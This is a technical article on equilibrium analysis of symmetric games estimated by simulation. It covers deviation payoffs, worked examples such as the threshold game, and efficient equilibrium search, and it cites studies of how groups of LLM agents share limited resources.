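# Equilibrium analysis of symmetric games with many AI agents

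## Symmetric games and payoffs estimated by simulation

In a symmetric game, every participant has the same options and the same incentives. Analysts use empirical game-theoretic analysis when they can't write down each participant's payoffs in advance. They simulate the participants together, average the payoffs, and look for equilibria in the resulting game. Symmetry reduces the number of cases they have to simulate.

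*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a motivating example in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with a cap on total traffic. An assistant that sends more requests gets more done for its user, but if too many do so, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants do not know one another, have no channel for agreeing on fair shares, and act too fast for their users to approve each request.

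*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests an arrangement like this with recent models. Each of four to sixteen simulated researchers had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight budget of API tokens that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. Idleness was often a bigger problem than greed. In teams of sixteen Claude Sonnet 5 agents, only 10% of the agents did anything. An analyst who modeled only greedy and restrained agents would have missed this idleness.

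### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The *players* of a game are its P agents. Each uses one of A *strategies*, and a strategy specifies what the player does in every circumstance. For example, sending forty requests a minute until the first rejection and ten a minute after that is a strategy, whereas sending forty requests now is an action. A *profile* gives the number of players using each strategy (in a game without symmetry, it has to specify which player uses which). Players may also randomise, each drawing a strategy independently from the same probability distribution, which is called a *mixture* and written σ.

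*Regret* is the most that one player could gain by changing strategy alone. At a *Nash equilibrium* regret is zero: nobody can do better by a change of their own, given what the others do. For a mixture,

regret(σ) = max over a of u_a(σ) − Σ_a σ_a u_a(σ),

where u_a(σ), the *deviation payoff*, is the expected payoff to one player who uses strategy a while all the others draw theirs from σ. The sum on the right is what a player earns by going along with the mixture.

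An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) includes a game in which nine agents each have one job left and one last chance to submit it. The larger of two servers can process six jobs and the smaller one two, and a lottery decides who gets in when a server has too many requests. If all nine choose the larger server, each succeeds with probability 6/9. An agent that switched alone to the smaller server would succeed for certain, so the regret is 1/3. The profile with seven agents on the larger server and two on the smaller is an equilibrium. An agent on the larger server has a 6/7 chance of success and would have only a 2/3 chance after switching, while the two on the smaller server already succeed for certain. This profile completes eight jobs, the most the servers can handle.

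But it requires two particular agents to go to the smaller server, and agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to decide which two. A *symmetric equilibrium* avoids this difficulty because every agent uses the same mixture. In this game, each agent would pick the smaller server with a probability of about 0.19 and finish its job about 81% of the time, and the group would complete roughly 7.3 jobs on average. In the experiment, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents instead chose the larger server in all 24 runs in which they knew how it could recover and saw a record of a successful request there, leaving two places on the smaller server unused.

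### What counts as an AI agent's strategy

A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the text in front of it, so the model's name alone does not identify a strategy. Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words to the instructions of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, describing how a failed server might come back. In one set of conditions, the share of missed deadlines fell from 60.9% to 6.8%. It therefore makes sense to treat each combination of model, instructions and tools as a separate strategy.

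Even that may be too loose. In a related test, Haiku agents with the same 69 words decided whether to try a server that the latest status report still listed as down. When the report was compact, 1.4% tried it, compared with 99.3% when a longer layout gave the same capacities but a separate observation time for each server. Formally, the two groups faced nearly the same game. A payoff measured for such a package therefore applies to the package with that particular interface, and may not hold after a redesign of the status page.

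Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing each agent's strategy before play begins. They ask a model to describe in plain language how it would play, under either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, and then have the same model turn the description into a Python program. The program follows a fixed rule, which can take into account what the other players have done so far. For each of three games, they generated 512 programs per attitude from each of three models. A person can read such a program before anyone deploys it. Because the model answers once at the start instead of in every round, it also becomes practical to simulate groups of hundreds. The drawback is that these programs are less like the assistants people actually use. The paper uses "agent" in the older, game-theoretic sense of anything that selects actions according to a strategy, which doesn't imply tools or scaffolding.

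An analyst can also define a strategy as either a single program or a pairing of model and attitude, from which each player receives a program at random. Willis and colleagues use pairings when they simulate users copying their more successful peers. They reason that a user can tell a friend which model and attitude they chose but seldom knows what code the assistant is running. Using pairings reduces the number of strategies from thousands to six.

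### From simulation to a game

When a game has no formula or table of payoffs, analysts may be able to estimate them by simulation, as with a busy online service. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys the methods. Analysts first choose a manageable set of strategies, because the set of all possible strategies is nearly always too large to analyze. They then simulate a profile of those strategies, which gives one payoff per player. They repeat the simulation many times, because both the environment and the strategies involve chance, and use each player's average payoff as the estimate for that profile. The estimates for all the profiles make up an *empirical game*, which analysts can solve with ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithms. The solution often suggests a strategy to add or a profile to simulate again, so analysts repeat the process.

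The earliest published example of the method that Wellman and colleagues could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on auctions that form supply chains. In 2002 Walsh and colleagues at IBM made the general case for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation, using pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. They also introduced the *heuristic payoff table*. Each row gives the number of agents playing each strategy in one profile, and the average payoff to each strategy in use. "Heuristic" refers to the strategies, which were rules of thumb. Soon afterwards, a research group at the University of Michigan gave the method its present name and developed it, partly by analysing past tournaments between trading programs.

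### Anonymous, symmetric and role-symmetric games

A table of counts is adequate only if the counts are all that matters. A game is *anonymous* if all players have the same set of strategies and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on how many of the others use each strategy. It is *symmetric* if all players also have the same payoff function.

Suppose the slowdown of the shared service depends only on how many assistants consume heavily, but one user loses a contract when a reply comes late while another hardly notices. This game is anonymous because it does not matter whose traffic causes the delay, but it is not symmetric because the same delay harms one user more than the other. If heavy traffic slowed down only the customers on the same machine, the game would not be anonymous either.

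In a *role-symmetric* game, players are divided into roles, such as buyers and sellers or paying and free customers. Players in the same role have the same available strategies and payoff function, and payoffs depend on how many players in each role use each strategy. A game with one role is symmetric. Any game is role-symmetric if each player has their own role, so treating a game as role-symmetric saves work only when there are few roles.

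None of this requires the agents to be alike. Assistants built on three rival models can play a symmetric game if every user could have picked any of the three and would have got the same results from a given model as any other user. The choice of model is then part of the strategy. It is less clear whether deployed agents meet that condition, and whether they choose independently of one another. Every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, a result that *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) traces to Nash's original work. The paper presents symmetric equilibrium as by far the most compelling solution for such games, since it describes players in identical positions identically.

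### Counting profiles

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the reduction with an auction. Three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another by sealed bid, and the winner of each pays what they bid. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what they have already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The three strategies are the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign strategies to particular bidders, but only ten combinations if the analyst just counts how many bidders use each strategy. They estimate the payoffs for each of the ten from 10,000 simulated auctions.

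| Profile | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 | Payoff to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders at 0.3 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 2 bidders at 0.3, 1 at 0.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 2 bidders at 0.3, 1 at 0.7 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 1 bidder at 0.3, 2 at 0.5 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 1 bidder at each fraction | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1 bidder at 0.3, 2 at 0.7 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 3 bidders at 0.5 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 2 bidders at 0.5, 1 at 0.7 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
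| 1 bidder at 0.5, 2 at 0.7 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 3 bidders at 0.7 | – | – | 22.0 |

Comparing rows that differ in one bidder's strategy shows whether a profile is an equilibrium. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who moved to 0.5 would earn 44.2 (second row), and one who moved to 0.7 would earn 28.9 (third row), so the profile has zero regret. It is the only equilibrium of this empirical game, but only narrowly. When all three use 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who moved to 0.3 would earn 36.9. These payoffs are averages of noisy data, and if that 0.1-point difference had gone the other way, the auction would have had a second equilibrium.

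The equilibrium can also change with the number of players. In a five-bidder version from the same survey, each bidder earns 37.6 when all use 0.3, but a bidder who switches to 0.5 alone earns 39.2. Everyone using 0.3 is therefore not an equilibrium with five bidders, though it is in the smaller auction.

In general, P players with A strategies have A^P combinations when identities matter and C(P+A−1, P) profiles when only the number of players using each strategy matters. Each profile corresponds to one way of lining up the players in order of strategy with A−1 dividers between the groups, so the number of profiles is the number of ways to choose the players' P places out of P+A−1. The three-bidder auction has C(5, 3) = 10 profiles. Twenty agents with three strategies, the upper end of what Walsh and colleagues studied, have 231 profiles instead of about 3.5 billion combinations. A hundred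 players have 5,151 profiles with three strategies but almost 97 million with six, so symmetry helps much more with many players than with many strategies.

Filling in the payoff table for those 231 profiles at the auction's rate of 10,000 runs per profile would take about 2.3 million simulations, each with twenty agents. This takes little computing when the agents are short programs, but it is very expensive when every move is a call to a language model. By comparison, Ezaki and colleagues ran twelve groups per condition.

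Even a full payoff table may not match the real service, because the simulator may be inaccurate or someone may deploy a strategy that the analyst left out. Willis and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions. Analysts of games with many AI agents therefore need to find out both which parts of the analysis symmetry makes tractable and whether the resulting equilibrium describes what real agents do.

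## Computing deviation payoffs from counts of opponents

To check whether a mixture is an equilibrium, an analyst needs the deviation payoff of every strategy. Symmetry shortens this calculation too, because the analyst can sum over the counts of opponents playing each strategy instead of over every assignment of strategies to individual opponents. With a hundred players and three strategies, the sum has 5,050 terms instead of about 10^47.

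### Deriving the formula

Suppose one player has settled on strategy a, and each of the P−1 opponents draws a strategy from the mixture σ. An *opponent configuration* c = (c_1, …, c_A) states how many opponents ended up with each strategy, so its entries add up to P−1. Write v_a(c) for the payoff to a player who uses a against configuration c. The deviation payoff is the average of these payoffs, weighted by how likely each configuration is:

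u_a(σ) = Σ_c v_a(c) · Pr(c).

To see how to find Pr(c), suppose there are three opponents, Ann, Bob and Cy. The probability that Ann and Bob draw strategy 1 and Cy draws strategy 2 is σ_1 · σ_1 · σ_2, because the draws are independent. The probability is the same if Ann or Bob is the one who draws strategy 2, since all three use the same mixture. These three cases make up the configuration with two opponents on strategy 1 and one on strategy 2, so its probability is 3σ_1²σ_2.

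In general, each assignment that produces configuration c has probability σ_1^(c_1) · σ_2^(c_2) · … · σ_A^(c_A). The number of such assignments is the *multinomial coefficient* (P−1)!/(c_1! c_2! … c_A!). The numerator counts the orders in which P−1 opponents can stand in line, and the denominator removes the orders that differ only by swapping opponents with the same strategy. Putting the pieces together gives

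u_a(σ) = Σ_c v_a(c) · (P−1)!/(c_1! … c_A!) · Π_j σ_j^(c_j).

Each factor relies on a different assumption. Writing the payoff as v_a(c) requires symmetry. Multiplying by the number of assignments requires all opponents to use the same mixture, so that the assignments are equally likely. The product of powers requires opponents to choose independently. If a shared cause made many agents choose alike, the expected payoff would still be the average of v_a(c) over configurations, but σ alone would no longer determine Pr(c).

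The formula does not use the deviating player's own mixture, so it also gives the deviation payoff of a strategy that nobody currently uses, which we need to test for equilibrium. Regret is the largest deviation payoff minus the average Σ_a σ_a u_a(σ). It is zero, and σ is a symmetric equilibrium, exactly when all the strategies in use earn the same and no unused strategy earns more. We don't need to test deviations to other mixtures, because each of them earns an average of the same u_a.

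In the game with nine agents and two servers, for instance, the deviation payoff for each server is a sum of nine terms, one for each possible number of opponents there, from zero to eight. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the equilibrium probability, about 0.19, that an agent chooses the smaller server.

### A worked example

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman illustrate the calculation with a small game in which three players each pick 1, 2 or 3. A player whose number is unique receives that number. If two players pick the same number, each of them loses that amount, and if all three do, everyone gets zero. The mixture is σ = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4).

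A player's two opponents can form six configurations. The table gives the probability of each configuration and each strategy's payoff against it.

| Opponents on 1, 2, 3 | Coefficient | Product of powers | Probability | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Payoff to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
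| 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying each payoff by the probability in its row and adding down the column gives

- u_1 = 0 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.63
- u_2 = 0.02 − 0.20 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.80 + 0.32 = −0.50
- u_3 = 0.03 + 0.30 − 0.24 + 0.75 − 1.20 + 0 = −0.36

A player who follows the mixture has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.5 × (−0.50) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.331. Switching to strategy 1 would yield 0.63, so the regret is 0.961 and the mixture is far from an equilibrium. Strategy 1 does well because the other players rarely choose it.

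This game is simple enough to solve by hand. Strategy a earns a when neither opponent picks it and −a when exactly one does, so

u_a(σ) = a · [(1 − σ_a)² − 2σ_a(1 − σ_a)] = a · (1 − σ_a)(1 − 3σ_a).

If every strategy has probability 1/3, all three deviation payoffs are zero and nobody can gain by switching. In any other mixture, some strategy has probability below 1/3 and a positive deviation payoff, while another has probability above 1/3 and a deviation payoff of zero or less. Players would gain by switching from the second to the first, so the uniform mixture is the only symmetric equilibrium. Players pick 3 no more often than 1 because a larger number raises the penalty for a clash as much as the prize.

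### A similar formula that gives different answers

Some work on empirical games uses a similar-looking formula. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) compute the probability of drawing each full profile of P players from the mixture. They weight the payoff to strategy a by these probabilities, sum over the profiles in which someone uses a, and divide by the probability that at least one player does, 1 − (1 − σ_a)^P. Wellman and colleagues list this version as an alternative for studying evolution in an infinite population.

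It does not give the payoff to a lone deviator. In the example, it gives about 0.80 for strategy 1, zero for strategy 2 and 0.55 for strategy 3, but the correct values are 0.63, −0.50 and −0.36. At the uniform mixture, where all three deviation payoffs are zero, it gives 0.32, 0.63 and 0.95. An analyst relying on it would reject the game's only symmetric equilibrium and conclude that everyone should switch to strategy 3.

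The normalised formula weights the profiles incorrectly. A profile with two players on strategy a should count twice as much as an equally likely profile with one, because two players receive the payoff to a. The formula counts both the same, which here gives too little weight to clashes. The Python library gameanalysis also works from full profiles, but it corrects for this by multiplying each profile's probability by the number of players on a and dividing by P · σ_a. This gives exactly the probability of the configuration that remains after removing one player on a.

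The formula for a deviation payoff also applies when the population is infinite. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) study groups drawn at random from an infinitely large population. They compute an individual's average payoff in the same way, by summing over the strategies of its co-players.

### Storing the game for fast computation

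An equilibrium search computes deviation payoffs for one mixture after another, often thousands of times. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman start from the usual way of storing a symmetric game, a lookup table from profiles to payoffs, and make seven successive changes that leave the mathematics the same.

With the lookup table, a program loops through the profiles that contain strategy a. For each profile, it removes one player on a, computes the multinomial coefficient and the product of powers, and adds the weighted payoff to a running total. It then repeats the loop for the next strategy. In the example, each strategy appears in six of the ten profiles.

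The first change is to store the profiles and payoffs in two *arrays*, rectangular grids of numbers with one column per profile. The program can then apply each step to all columns at once, which is much faster than looping over them. This makes it harder to look up the payoffs of a single profile, but Wiedenbeck and Brinkman accept this because computing deviation payoffs takes far more time than these lookups.

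Next, they store the multinomial coefficients instead of recalculating them for every new mixture σ, since the coefficients depend on the number of players and strategies but not on σ.

Some of the stored coefficients are duplicates. Removing a player on strategy 1 from the profile (2, 1, 0) leaves the opponents (1, 1, 0), as does removing a player on strategy 2 from (1, 2, 0) or one on strategy 3 from (1, 1, 1). The array therefore holds the same coefficient three times, and the program computes the same probability three times. The payoff array also has blanks wherever a profile does not include a strategy.

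The third change removes both problems by using one column per opponent configuration instead of one per profile. The example shrinks from ten columns to six, and every cell of the payoff array is used. For large groups, though, this saves little storage. There are C(P+A−1, P) profiles and C(P+A−2, P−1) configurations, a ratio of (P+A−1)/P. With a hundred players and six strategies, the number of columns falls from about 96.6 million to 92.0 million, or roughly 5%. The change doesn't reduce the amount of simulation either. Both layouts of the example contain the same 18 payoffs, and the payoff to strategy a against configuration c still comes from simulating the profile formed by adding one player on a to c.

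The larger benefit is that the program computes the configuration probabilities once instead of A times. A player faces the same P−1 opponents, drawing from the same mixture, whichever strategy it considers, so one list of probabilities serves every strategy, like the single probability column in the table above. The program then multiplies this list by each row of payoffs. Testing an additional strategy that no opponent uses takes only one more row.

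The fourth change is to multiply each payoff by its coefficient in advance and store only the product, which works because neither depends on σ. For strategy 1 in the example, the stored values are 0, −2, −2, 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the products of powers, 0.01, 0.05, 0.04, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16, and adding the results again gives 0.63. The paper's appendix has an error at this step. It prints the probabilities, which already include the coefficients, where the products of powers belong.

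### Why large games need logarithms

The coefficients soon exceed 9.2 × 10^18, roughly the largest value a signed 64-bit integer can hold. With five strategies and 32 players, the largest coefficient is about 6.1 × 10^18, which occurs when the 31 opponents split as evenly as possible. Adding one more player raises it to 2.8 × 10^19, which overflows. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman list the largest safe number of players for each number of strategies: 67 for two strategies, 44 for three, 29 for six and 25 for ten.

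Their fifth change is to store the logarithm of each weighted payoff. Write λ_a(c) for the logarithm of v_a(c) times the coefficient. A configuration then contributes

exp( λ_a(c) + Σ_j c_j log σ_j )

to the deviation payoff, and summing these contributions gives u_a(σ). A standard function returns the logarithm of a factorial directly, so the program never has to write out the enormous number itself. Powers turn into multiplications and multiplications into additions, which is also slightly faster.

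Negative numbers and zero have no logarithm, so the payoffs must first be positive. An analyst can always make them positive by multiplying them all by one positive number and adding one constant. The configuration probabilities sum to one, so this changes every deviation payoff in the same way and doesn't affect the comparison between strategies. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman rescale payoffs to run from 0.00001 to 1,000. In the example, the deviation payoffs become approximately 605, 417 and 440, and reversing the rescaling restores 0.63, −0.50 and −0.36. If a strategy has probability zero, the program replaces the zero with a tiny positive number so that it can take the logarithm.

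Wiedenbeck and Brinkman tested how much this rounding affects accuracy. They generated ten random games for each combination of 2 to 512 players and 2 to 20 strategies that fitted within a memory limit, and computed deviation payoffs for 1,000 mixtures in each game. The largest errors occurred in games with hundreds of players and 32-bit numbers, and even those were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of payoffs. Measurement noise in an empirical game will usually be far larger than these errors.

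The last two changes are to run the calculation on a graphics processor and to process mixtures in batches. The calculation now consists of simple arithmetic on large arrays, which graphics processors are built to do, and moving it to one requires little more than declaring a different type of array. Batches are useful because search methods often start from as many as a hundred different mixtures, although in a large game a single mixture can occupy the whole processor. Together the changes make equilibrium searches roughly ten thousand times faster.

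In games with several roles, a single list of opponent configurations does not work for every player. In a market with ten buyers and ten sellers, for example, a buyer faces nine buyers and ten sellers, whereas a seller faces ten buyers and nine sellers. An analyst can keep a separate list for each role or return to full profiles. The gameanalysis library uses full profiles.

### How deviation payoffs respond to the mixture

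Some search methods also need to know how each deviation payoff changes when the mixture changes. Differentiating the formula with respect to the probability of strategy s gives

∂u_a/∂σ_s = Σ_c v_a(c) · (P−1)!/(c_1! … c_A!) · c_s · σ_s^(c_s − 1) · Π_{j≠s} σ_j^(c_j).

Each term of the derivative of u_a(σ) with respect to σ_s is the corresponding term of u_a(σ) multiplied by c_s/σ_s. A program can therefore reuse the terms it has already computed, but it must do so for every pair of strategies a and s, which makes derivative-based methods slower.

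In the example, the derivatives of u_1 with respect to the three probabilities are −1.8, 1.6 and 1.6. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising σ_1 means lowering at least one of the other two. Moving probability from strategy 2 to strategy 1 changes u_1 at a rate of −1.8 − 1.6 = −3.4, so moving one percentage point lowers u_1 from 0.63 to about 0.596.

A related identity, which Peña and colleagues use for games with two strategies, explains this number. The rate of change equals the number of opponents times the expected effect of switching one of them. Here there are two opponents, and switching one from strategy 2 to strategy 1 lowers the payoff of a player on strategy 1 by an average of 1.7. If the effect per opponent stays the same, a change in the mixture therefore changes deviation payoffs more in a larger group.

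### The threshold game

A two-strategy game shows how the number of players alone can change incentives. In the *threshold game*, each of P players either cooperates or defects. If at least T of them cooperate, everyone receives a benefit b. Each defector also keeps 1, which cooperators give up. On the shared online service, cooperating could mean holding back requests. The service stays fast if enough assistants hold back, and those that don't hold back get extra work done whether or not it stays fast. Willis and colleagues call this game the Collective Risk Dilemma and use b = 2, a threshold of half the group, and groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

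Let x be the probability with which each opponent cooperates. An opponent configuration is now just a number k, the cooperators among the P−1 opponents. If k is T or more, the group reaches the threshold whatever the remaining player does. If k is T−2 or less, it falls short either way. In both cases defecting earns exactly 1 more. Only when k = T−1 does the player's choice decide the outcome, and then defecting forfeits b. The gain from defecting is therefore

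u_D(x) − u_C(x) = 1 − b · Pr(k = T−1) = 1 − b · C(P−1, T−1) · x^(T−1) · (1−x)^(P−T).

If the threshold is at least two, universal defection is an equilibrium, because a single cooperator cannot reach the threshold. A symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation requires the gain from defecting to be zero, so the probability of being decisive must equal 1/b. That probability is highest at x = (T−1)/(P−1), when the expected number of cooperating opponents is T−1. If its maximum is below 1/b, defecting is better against every mixture.

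Peña and colleagues show that when the threshold is more than one player but less than the whole group, there are two symmetric equilibria with partial cooperation if the peak is above a critical level, one if it is exactly at that level, and none if it is below. When there are two, the one with more cooperation is stable under *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. The one with less is a tipping point, below which cooperation dies out. These results also hold if the cost of cooperating varies with the number of cooperators, provided the cost is always positive and is smaller than the benefit when the player is decisive.

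The next table applies the formula to the group sizes that Willis and colleagues use, with the threshold at half the group.

| Players | Threshold | Highest probability of being decisive | Smallest gain from defecting if b = 2 | Smallest b that allows some cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 20 |

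The probability of being decisive falls in a larger group because the number of cooperators varies more. Its standard deviation is about 4 with 64 players and 8 with 256, so any particular number becomes less likely. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group roughly halves this probability and doubles the benefit needed to sustain cooperation.

Suppose b = 12. With four players, in the better of the two partly cooperative equilibria, each player cooperates with probability of about 0.82 and the group reaches its threshold 98% of the time. With 64 players, each cooperates with probability 0.53 and the group reaches its threshold about 73% of the time. With 256 players, universal defection is the only symmetric equilibrium. The benefit, the cost of cooperating and the required share of cooperators are the same in all three groups.

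The threshold in this comparison grows with the group, but adding players to a group with a fixed threshold does not help either. Nöldeke and Peña prove in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that, for thresholds above one, both the expected payoff and the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium fall as the group grows. For example, with b = 3 and a threshold of two, four players succeed about 76% of the time in that equilibrium, and five succeed about 69%. The fifth player could help, but everyone cooperates less often in the larger group, which more than cancels out the extra help.

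At b = 2, the value Willis and colleagues chose, universal defection is the only symmetric equilibrium for all four group sizes, and everyone earns 1. Some asymmetric equilibria are better. With 64 players, for example, it is an equilibrium for exactly 32 to cooperate. Each cooperator earns 2 and would get 1 by defecting, while each defector earns 3 and would get 2 by cooperating. The average payoff is 2.5, the highest possible. But as in the two-server game, nothing in the game determines which 32 should cooperate. The agents in that paper play twenty rounds and learn after each how many cooperated, so their programs could in principle split into cooperators and defectors over time.

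## How large a game can be solved once its payoffs are known

If the payoff table is complete and exact, solving the game means searching for a mixture with zero regret. With three strategies, every mixture is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for everyone using the same strategy. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend two search methods, replicator dynamics and gradient descent. Both start from a mixture, compute its deviation payoffs, adjust the probabilities and repeat.

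### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics can describe a changing population, but here it serves only as a search procedure. Each step multiplies the probability of every strategy by its deviation payoff, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

new σ_a = σ_a · u_a(σ) / Σ_j σ_j u_j(σ).

The denominator is the average payoff, so a strategy becomes more likely if it earns more than average and less likely if it earns less.

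The rule fails if payoffs can be negative. In the game where three players each pick 1, 2 or 3, the mixture (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) has deviation payoffs of 0.63, −0.50 and −0.36, and the rule would give strategy 1 a probability of −0.19. The rescaled payoffs of 605, 417 and 440 avoid this problem. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 60.5, 208.3 and 176.0, and dividing these by their sum, 444.8, gives the new mixture (0.136, 0.468, 0.396). On the original payoff scale, regret falls from 0.96 to 0.78. After ten steps the mixture is about (0.32, 0.34, 0.34) and regret is 0.03, so the search is approaching the uniform equilibrium.

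Rescaling also sets the step size. In this example it is equivalent to adding 3 to every payoff, since multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't affect the rule. Adding 30 instead would raise the probability of strategy 1 only from 0.100 to 0.103, because the payoffs would then differ by a few percent.

A strategy with probability zero stays at zero, however much it would earn. If everyone picks 1, for example, the mixture never changes, even though a player who switched to 3 would gain 3. The starting mixture therefore has to include every strategy that might be part of the equilibrium.

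### Gradient descent on the sum of gains

The second method turns the search into a minimisation problem. Write ū(σ) for the average payoff and add up what a player could gain by switching to each strategy that earns more than average:

g(σ) = Σ_a max(0, u_a(σ) − ū(σ)).

This sum, g, is zero at a symmetric equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Gradient descent calculates how g changes with each probability and takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. The step can leave probabilities that are negative or don't sum to one, so the program then moves to the nearest valid mixture.

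At (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), only strategy 1 earns more than average, and g is 0.961. Its derivatives with respect to the three probabilities are −2.73, 2.46 and 3.24. With a step size of 0.01, the probabilities become 0.1273, 0.4754 and 0.3676, which sum to 0.9703. Adding 0.0099 to each gives (0.137, 0.485, 0.378).

Both methods raise the probability of strategy 1 by almost the same amount. Replicator dynamics takes most of that increase from strategy 2, which currently has the lowest payoff. Gradient descent takes more from strategy 3 because it also accounts for how payoffs would change. Clashes on strategy 3 reduce payoffs the most, so making them rarer raises the average payoff and leaves less to gain from switching strategies.

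### Restarts and missed equilibria

Neither replicator dynamics nor gradient descent is certain to reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Replicator dynamics circles that point and drifts slightly further away with every step, while gradient descent moves towards it. But in other games, gradient descent can get stuck at mixtures where players could still gain by switching but every small change increases g.

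A search may also find some equilibria and miss others. The threshold game with 64 players, a threshold of 32 and b = 12 has three symmetric equilibria, in which each player cooperates with probability 0 (universal defection), about 0.45 or about 0.53. The equilibrium at 0.45 is a tipping point, so replicator dynamics moves away from it on either side and finds it only by starting there. An analyst who used only starting points below 0.45 would find universal defection and wrongly conclude that cooperation cannot last. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds the equilibrium at 0.45 from any starting point between roughly 0.34 and 0.49.

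Wiedenbeck and Brinkman therefore run both methods from many evenly spaced starting mixtures, often a hundred, for a fixed number of steps. They discard every end point whose regret is above a chosen tolerance ε and merge end points that lie very close together. The remaining points are approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

The regret filter takes only one more calculation of deviation payoffs per end point. It guarantees that everything on the list is an equilibrium to within the tolerance, but not that the list is complete. If the list is empty, the search has failed, because every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium.

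The two methods often find different equilibria. In one game with 100 players and three strategies, both found the same three equilibria, replicator dynamics found another two, and gradient descent found another six. In a second game, replicator dynamics found four and gradient descent found two. In a third, replicator dynamics found three and gradient descent found ten. More gradient descent runs than replicator dynamics runs ended at points that were not equilibria. With replicator dynamics, the more common problem was that some equilibria attracted so many starting points that it missed others. These games are illustrations, and the paper does not give success rates across a large sample.

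Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Scarf's simplicial subdivision cuts the triangle of mixtures (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) into small pieces, follows a path to one that must contain an equilibrium, then cuts that piece up again. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman report that such methods are many orders of magnitude slower than local search, so it makes sense to restart a fast but unreliable method instead. They also tried *fictitious play*, which at every step shifts some weight to whichever strategy currently earns the most. It worked poorly in large symmetric games because it had trouble converging to a mixture of several strategies.

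### Timing experiments

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman timed their programs on an AMD Threadripper 2990WX processor and NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, both from 2018. They first measured how long it took to compute deviation payoffs for 1,024 mixtures in games with four strategies, with a memory limit of about one gigabyte. The final version of their data structure handled 384 players in less time than the original lookup table took for 12. The 384-player game has 9.5 million opponent configurations, while the table for the 12-player game has 455 profiles.

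They then timed complete equilibrium searches in games with four strategies, using 100 starting mixtures and 1,000 steps from each. Replicator dynamics ran about ten thousand times faster than in the previous implementation. Gradient descent took roughly ten times as long as replicator dynamics. It was too slow to be worth including in older software, but the new data structure makes it practical to run both.

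The largest game in this test had 512 players and 22.5 million opponent configurations. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman describe the time for 100 runs of either method on it as reasonable. A full set of replicator runs computes deviation payoffs 100,000 times, so it evaluates more than two trillion configuration probabilities.

Every run had the same number of steps, so these times measure speed, not how often a run succeeds. The games that Wiedenbeck and Brinkman plot have fairly smooth payoffs, built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves. Games with many abrupt thresholds may need more restarts.

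### Why extra strategies are harder than extra players

The next table shows how quickly the number of opponent configurations grows. The storage figures assume four bytes for each count and each payoff, as in the version for graphics processors.

| Strategies | Configurations with 100 players | Storage with 100 players | Configurations with 200 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,050 | 0.1 MB | 20,100 |
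| 4 | 171,700 | 5.5 MB | 1.4 million |
| 5 | 4.4 million | 177 MB | 69 million |
| 6 | 92 million | 4.4 GB | 2.8 billion |
| 7 | 1.6 billion | 90 GB | 96 billion |
| 8 | 24 billion | 1.6 TB | 2.8 trillion |

Besides the memory for the payoffs, a program needs about the same amount for intermediate results. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman say it is entirely reasonable to store a game with 100 players and six strategies, which would barely fit on one of their graphics cards. Adding a seventh strategy would require about twenty times as much memory.

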